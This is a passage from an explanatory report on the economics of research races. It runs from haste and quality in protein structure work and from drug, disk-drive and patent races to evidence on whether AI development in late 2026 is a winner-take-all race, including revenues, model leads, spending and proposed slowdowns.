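The average project took about 21 months from X-ray data to deposit, so high-potential projects saved roughly a ninth of that time. Hill and Stein treat the timing results more cautiously than the quality results because the archive does not record how long a team spent growing its crystals. That step can take longer than everything else and strongly affects quality.

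Controlling for the size of the molecule reduces the quality gap only slightly, from 0.67 to 0.61, which suggests the gap does not arise mainly because important proteins are harder to work with. Hill and Stein also found a similar gap among papers in the same journal, so journals' weaker checks do not fully explain it.

The best comparison uses structural genomics groups, whose federally funded scientists had the job of depositing a wide variety of structures. Being first matters less to them, because only about 20 percent of their structures appear in a journal, compared with more than 80 percent of other scientists' structures. If structures of important proteins were worse only because those proteins are harder to work on, quality should fall equally with importance for both groups. It fell more steeply for the other scientists, who had more reason to publish first. The groups may differ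 in other ways, but to explain this result, a difference would have to affect important proteins in particular.

Hill and Stein also ran a survey experiment with researchers in several sciences. They randomly varied how competitive a described project seemed, and when it seemed very competitive, researchers said they would work faster and run fewer quality checks. People may not do what they say in a survey, but because of the random assignment, the result can't be explained by competitive projects being harder. The experiment also extends the finding beyond one field and measures something close to precaution.

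### The cost of the haste

Later teams repaired most of the lost quality by depositing better versions of the same structures. The main long-run cost was the money they spent on this, since improving a structure usually means starting a new experiment. Assuming each repeat costs $120,000, Hill and Stein estimate the total at $2.3 billion to $6.6 billion since the archive opened in 1971, equivalent to about 19,000 to 55,000 repeated experiments. Other assumptions about that price give a wider range of $1.5 billion to $8.8 billion.

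Other scientists can correct a poor protein structure, whereas skipped safety tests may cause irreversible harm. So although the study supports the claim that competition reduces care, it can't show how much harm would follow in a more dangerous field. The prospect of greater losses might even make people there more careful, as it does in several of the AI models.

Teams rushed even though second place was worth a good deal. Hill and Stein (2023), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, compared the winners and losers of races to publish a structure. Losing teams were only 2.6 percent less likely to publish at all, but about 20 percent less likely to publish in a top journal. Hill and Stein concluded that these races are not winner-take-all.

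In a survey of 877 structural biologists described by iSchools, an association of university information schools, respondents overestimated both their chance of losing a race and the harm from losing. They put the chance at 27 percent on average. Hill told Kellogg Insight (2025), a business school magazine, that scientists think the consequences are catastrophic when they probably are not. People act on the reward they expect if they lose, so a model that uses the actual reward may predict too little haste. Telling competitors how well losers actually do could slow such a race without changing the prizes.

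### Races for drugs, disk drives and patents

Other field studies test whether companies respond to their rivals as race models predict. *Racing to Invest?* (Cockburn and Henderson, 1994) examined individual research programs at ten large drug companies. Companies often invest in the same disease at the same time because a scientific advance has made progress easier for all of them. After accounting for such shared opportunities, Cockburn and Henderson found that a company's spending was only weakly related to its rivals' spending. They also found that a company's research was more productive when its rivals' research succeeded. These results fit an industry with several prizes and large spillovers better than a winner-take-all race.

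Lerner (1997), in *An Empirical Exploration of a Technology Race*, found more sign of racing among makers of computer disk drives between 1971 and 1988. Companies behind the technological leader were more likely than the leader to introduce better drives. This fits Arrow's replacement effect better than Harris and Vickers's race model, in which leaders work harder. Followers may also have found it easier to improve because the leader had already shown what was possible.

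In *Does Winning a Patent Race Lead to More Follow-On Innovation?*, Thompson and Kuhn (2020) identified races by searching patent applications for teams that had sought patents on the same invention at nearly the same time. They found that such races were common, especially in information technology, and that winners went on to do more research that built on the invention. The prize can therefore be larger than the invention's own profits, because a patent can also bring a lead in later research.

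These three studies differ on how strongly rivals respond to each other, and the effect appears to vary by industry. None of them measures how much care companies take. A drug company might change its research budget only slightly in response to rivals but change its testing schedule a lot, or the reverse.

### Spillovers and business stealing

Economists call a firm's gains at its rivals' expense "business stealing". Knowledge spillovers instead help other firms, which learn from research they did not pay for. In *Identifying Technology Spillovers and Product Market Rivalry*, Bloom, Schankerman and Van Reenen (2013) measured both effects among American companies between 1981 and 2001.

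They separated the effects by measuring how close companies were in technology and, independently, in the products they sold. Two companies may patent similar electronics but sell to different customers, so each can learn from the other without losing sales. Others sell competing products based on different technologies. A company's market value tended to rise when companies with similar technology did more research, and to fall when its product rivals did.

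The spillover effect was much larger. Bloom and colleagues estimated that research earned a return of about 55 percent for the economy and 21 percent for the company that paid for it. Using more recent data, Lucking, Bloom and Van Reenen (2019) estimated in *Have R&D Spillovers Declined in the 21st Century?* that the return to society was about four times the private return. Both estimates imply that companies do too little research overall, even though some of what they earn from it comes at their rivals' expense.

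These are averages over many companies and projects, so they don't rule out excessive racing for a particular prize. They also measure economic gains and leave out the risk of a rare catastrophe. If one project in a thousand caused a disaster larger than all the gains from the others, data from years without a disaster would still show a high return.

A field can also have too little research and too much haste at the same time. Structural biology produces knowledge that many other scientists use, so society may want more of it, yet competition leads teams to do their most important work less carefully. Spillovers can worsen the shortage when the research is about safety. If rivals can copy a company's better safety test, the company bears the whole cost of developing it but receives only part of the benefit. It may therefore invest too little in finding such tests even if it faces no pressure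 to finish first.

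## Checking whether the AI industry is a winner-take-all race

The AI market in late 2026 is not winner-take-all. The second-largest independent AI developer earns more than half as much as the largest, and competitors usually match a new public model within months. But people who call AI a winner-take-all race often mean a prize that nobody has won yet, such as control of the first AGI. Today's sales are only weak evidence about who would share that prize.

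Some of the inputs that a race model needs come from company accounts, and others are guesses:

| Input | Evidence in late 2026 | Quality |
|---|---|---|
| Division of current sales | Company accounts | Measured, with disputes about definitions |
| Length of a lead between public models | Test scores and release dates | Measured, but varies with the test |
| Length of a lead between private models | Companies' occasional disclosures | Mostly hidden |
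| Spending to win the race | Capital outlays, losses, contracts | Mixed with spending to serve customers |
| Gain from building AGI first | Forecasts and arguments | Guess |
| Effect of a lead on the odds of that gain | Values chosen by modellers | Guess |
| Willingness to join a pause | Statements and a few costly steps | Mostly guess |

### Who earns what

Anthropic's revenue reached $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026 (Nolan, *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, 2026), and OpenAI's reached $10 billion (The Straits Times, *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion*, 2026). OpenAI's revenue was 59 percent of Anthropic's. These figures leave out Google and other large companies that sell AI alongside many other products.

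Anthropic overtook OpenAI in revenue during 2026, even though OpenAI's revenue roughly doubled. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) tracks annualized revenue, which is recent revenue scaled up to a full year. Between the end of 2025 and August 2026, Anthropic's rose from $9 billion to about $65 billion, and OpenAI's from about $21 billion to just over $40 billion. In a winner-take-all market, OpenAI would have lost most of its sales when it fell behind.

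Even these figures are uncertain. Mills (2026), in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*, put OpenAI's annualized revenue at $50 billion in October, but Parekh (2026), in *AI: Anthropic vs OpenAI, the Frontier Scoreboard*, still had it heading for about $70 billion in late November. Anthropic's was $81 billion on October 31, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). OpenAI's share of the two companies' combined revenue is 38 percent with the lower figure and 46 percent with the higher one.

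The prize is the extra profit from winning, not revenue. Landymore (2026) reports in *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* that Anthropic made an operating loss in the third quarter and that OpenAI lost $10.9 billion. Both companies are competing for profits they hope to make later.

Investors' valuations reflect expected future profits, but they don't show whether the industry is winner-take-all. Parekh puts Anthropic at about $1.2 trillion and OpenAI at $1.25 trillion. Investors might value the companies about equally because they expect them to share the market, or because they think each has an even chance of taking all of it.

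### How long a lead lasts

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, show how quickly followers catch up. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, took the day each major one became available and looked back to the first day that a public proprietary model had matched its score:

| Open-weight model | Days behind at release |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 71 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 130 |
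| Kimi K3 | 95 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 |
| Amazon Ergo | 175 |

The lag then grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open-weight model. On December 3, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind.

Other measures give longer lags. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts the lag at about 4.4 months, based on the length of the tasks models can complete. For proprietary models, that length doubles every 5.5 months, so a 4.4-month lag means they can handle tasks about 1.7 times as long as open models can. In cybersecurity, the lag is six to seven months, according to Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

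The leading American companies are closer to each other. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that they are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). With the decisiveness that Gan fitted to his model, a three-month lead over a single rival gives a 56 percent chance of winning. Measured leads cannot confirm that level of decisiveness, because they show how far ahead a company is but not how much the lead improves its chance of winning.

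How often the lead in AI capability changes depends on the index used to measure it. In May, *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) described AI companies as trading places on the leaderboards every month. On the index that Raschka used, Anthropic's models were the first public models to reach two high scores, one in June and the other at the start of September, and an Anthropic model led on December 3, though other companies may have led in between. On an index from the research group Epoch AI, Parekh found that the best public models from Anthropic and OpenAI were tied in late November.

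A short lead can still be valuable if customers pay much more for the best model, but followers limit that premium. Mozilla found that the best open-weight model trailed the leader by three points on one index and cost 60 percent as much. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) describes the fear that models will become a commodity, which buyers choose mainly on price, so that being first would bring only a few months of high profit margins. But matching a leader's old score does not necessarily win its customers. According to the same paper, nobody used DeepSeek-R1 for economically valuable work, although it was only 130 days behind on Raschka's measure.

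### What the spending figures measure

Capital spending by Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft totaled more than $210 billion in the third quarter, 84 percent more than a year earlier, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). Their combined plans for all of 2026 total $720 billion to $740 billion.

The quarter's outlays were almost eight times the combined revenue of Anthropic and OpenAI, but this comparison does not measure rent dissipation, which is how much of the prize's value the race uses up. Much of the money pays for data centers that serve customers, and Miller (2026), in *Alphabet, Microsoft earnings reveal surging AI demand as spending soars*, reports strong growth in the cloud businesses of Alphabet and Microsoft. The buildings and chips also last for years, so comparing their full cost with one quarter's revenue is misleading.

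Suppose a company spends 100 on computing power. It uses 40 for research and 60 to serve customers, who pay more than 60 for the service. At most, the 40 spent on research counts towards rent dissipation. If the company would have spent 15 on research even without rivals, the race caused only 25 of it. To turn that into a share of the prize, we would also need to know what the prize is worth.

For AI developers, the research share is known only roughly. Gan cites estimates of roughly half of spending on computing power, or a little more, but these include safety research. A company's losses are no better a measure, because they depend on how much customers pay as well as how much the company spends to get ahead.

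Long contracts make some of the spending hard to reverse. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic has $900.9 billion in purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for computing capacity and related infrastructure, and expects to incur $451.6 billion of that by the end of 2030. That is more than $100 billion a year, compared with annualized revenue of $81 billion, so Anthropic is betting on further growth. Parekh puts OpenAI's commitments at about $750 billion.

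These contracts are more like the up-front payment in Loury's model than the yearly costs in Lee and Wilde's. But a developer that fell behind could still use the computing capacity to serve customers or try to rent it out.

### Whether there is a finish line

The main argument for a lasting advantage is that AI can speed up AI research. A company with the best model could use it to build a better one and pull further ahead. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because of this process, called recursive self-improvement.

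Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, cite METR's estimate that Anthropic is progressing at about twice its historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR guessed that AI caused about 80 percent of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues now think AI able to replace a company's entire human research staff will probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down.

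Suppose company A is three months ahead of company B, and a company's progress doubles in speed once its AI reaches a certain level. In the three months after A reaches that level and before B does, A makes as much progress as it used to make in six months, while B makes three months' worth. A's lead, measured at the old speed, therefore grows from three months of progress to six. After that, both move at the same speed and the gap stops growing. If every improvement speeds up the next one, the gap keeps widening. If improvements get harder to find, A slows down first and B closes in.

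Arbel and Tokson expect the last of these outcomes. They argue that diminishing returns are normal in technology, and that hardware, industrial capacity and electricity will limit growth. Competitors would then catch up soon after their own systems began to improve themselves. Amodei observes that self-improvement is starting across the industry. This also weakens the case for a lasting lead, because a speed-up that every leading company shares gives none of them much of an advantage.

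Arbel and Tokson also argue that AI competition has no finish line. A country that develops a new military use of AI gets only a temporary advantage, because others copy it. To win for good, it would have to conquer its rival, destroy the rival's ability to do AI research or force it into permanent submission. Arbel and Tokson also see few network effects in the economy. Network effects make a product more useful as more people use it, which helps a leader keep its customers.

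Their best evidence is how quickly AI knowledge spreads. OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024 and revealed little about how it worked. Competitors still learned from the release that the approach worked, and the Chinese company DeepSeek released a reasoning model four months later. Companies also train models on a rival's outputs, a method called distillation. Anthropic has accused three Chinese companies of doing this through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges.

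Leads in some technologies last for decades. Arbel and Tokson cite stealth aircraft and the most advanced chipmaking machines, which depend on heavy investment and on manufacturing skills that are hard to write down. They think AI methods spread more easily, but their argument is weaker for models that a company keeps to itself. Outsiders can't use an unreleased model, so they can't distill it or learn from it which approach worked. Parekh reports that OpenAI has an unreleased model that predicts text better than its best public one. If companies use their strongest models mainly for their own research, followers may catch up more slowly than the record of public releases suggests.

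Even if Arbel and Tokson are right that there is no finish line, companies may still have reason to hurry. In Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin*, nobody ever wins outright, yet two firms competing for market share run a large risk of disaster. Arbel and Tokson also claim that a temporary lead brings little reward, which, if true, would weaken the incentive to hurry.

Beliefs about the reward may matter more than the reward itself, as they did among the structural biologists who overestimated how much losing a race would hurt them. Arbel and Tokson warn that calling AI a race can make it one, because each country treats the other's investment as a threat. They accept that superintelligence could bring enormous strategic advantages, but they oppose racing to build it because of the danger of building it before anyone can control it.

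### What developers have said and done

In January 2026, Hassabis said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor joined, which committed Google DeepMind to nothing unless the others agreed. In July, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to control the pace of automated AI development. They wrote that every company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone.

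Amodei wants a slowdown but not a pause. In his September essay, he proposed limits on the pace of progress, to be agreed first among companies in democratic countries and then with authoritarian governments. He also committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators employee-like access, which would help rivals verify an agreement. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he called a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because he believes authoritarian states must not build AI first.

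The second essay, published on November 30, also announced steps that Anthropic was taking without waiting for its rivals. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, lists them:

- It delayed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment.
- It paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve.
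- It is moving more than 100 staff to alignment, security and safeguards, in addition to dozens who moved earlier.
- For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on improving future models.

Anthropic delayed one training run but did not stop its research. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), Lifland reports that this delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days in the AI Futures Project's model, though he thinks this is a slight underestimate.

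Waiting periods have a larger effect in the model if developers keep to them throughout takeoff:

| Wait before using a new model for research | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days, as Amodei proposes for a law | about 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

Gould and Bostock (2026) used the same model in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* and found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. The effect is limited because researchers carry on with the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. Because both sets of figures come from the same model, they don't independently confirm each other. All the estimated delays are well short of the extra year or two that Amodei had said could greatly reduce the risk.

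Some critics want much more. Lifland favors pausing AI research and development as soon as possible while trying to negotiate an international slowdown. Häggström's *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026) compares the 14-day wait to slowing a car from 90 to 85 kilometers an hour in thick fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon.

Anthropic's steps show that a company may slow down somewhat even if its rivals have not agreed to do the same. One possible reason is that restraint also has benefits. Amodei says that responsible practices help Anthropic recruit, and that other companies copy a practice once candidates turn them down for lacking it. A model in which precaution only slows a firm down leaves out these benefits.

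The training delay is a weak test of whether Anthropic would give up a lead. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race this close. With Gan's fitted decisiveness, if a lab fell six weeks behind one evenly matched rival, its chance of winning would drop from 50 to about 47 percent. But if the delay sets a lab back by only three days of progress, as the AI Futures Project's model implies, that chance drops by just 0.2 percentage points. The main cost to Anthropic may then be lost sales from having its next model ready later.
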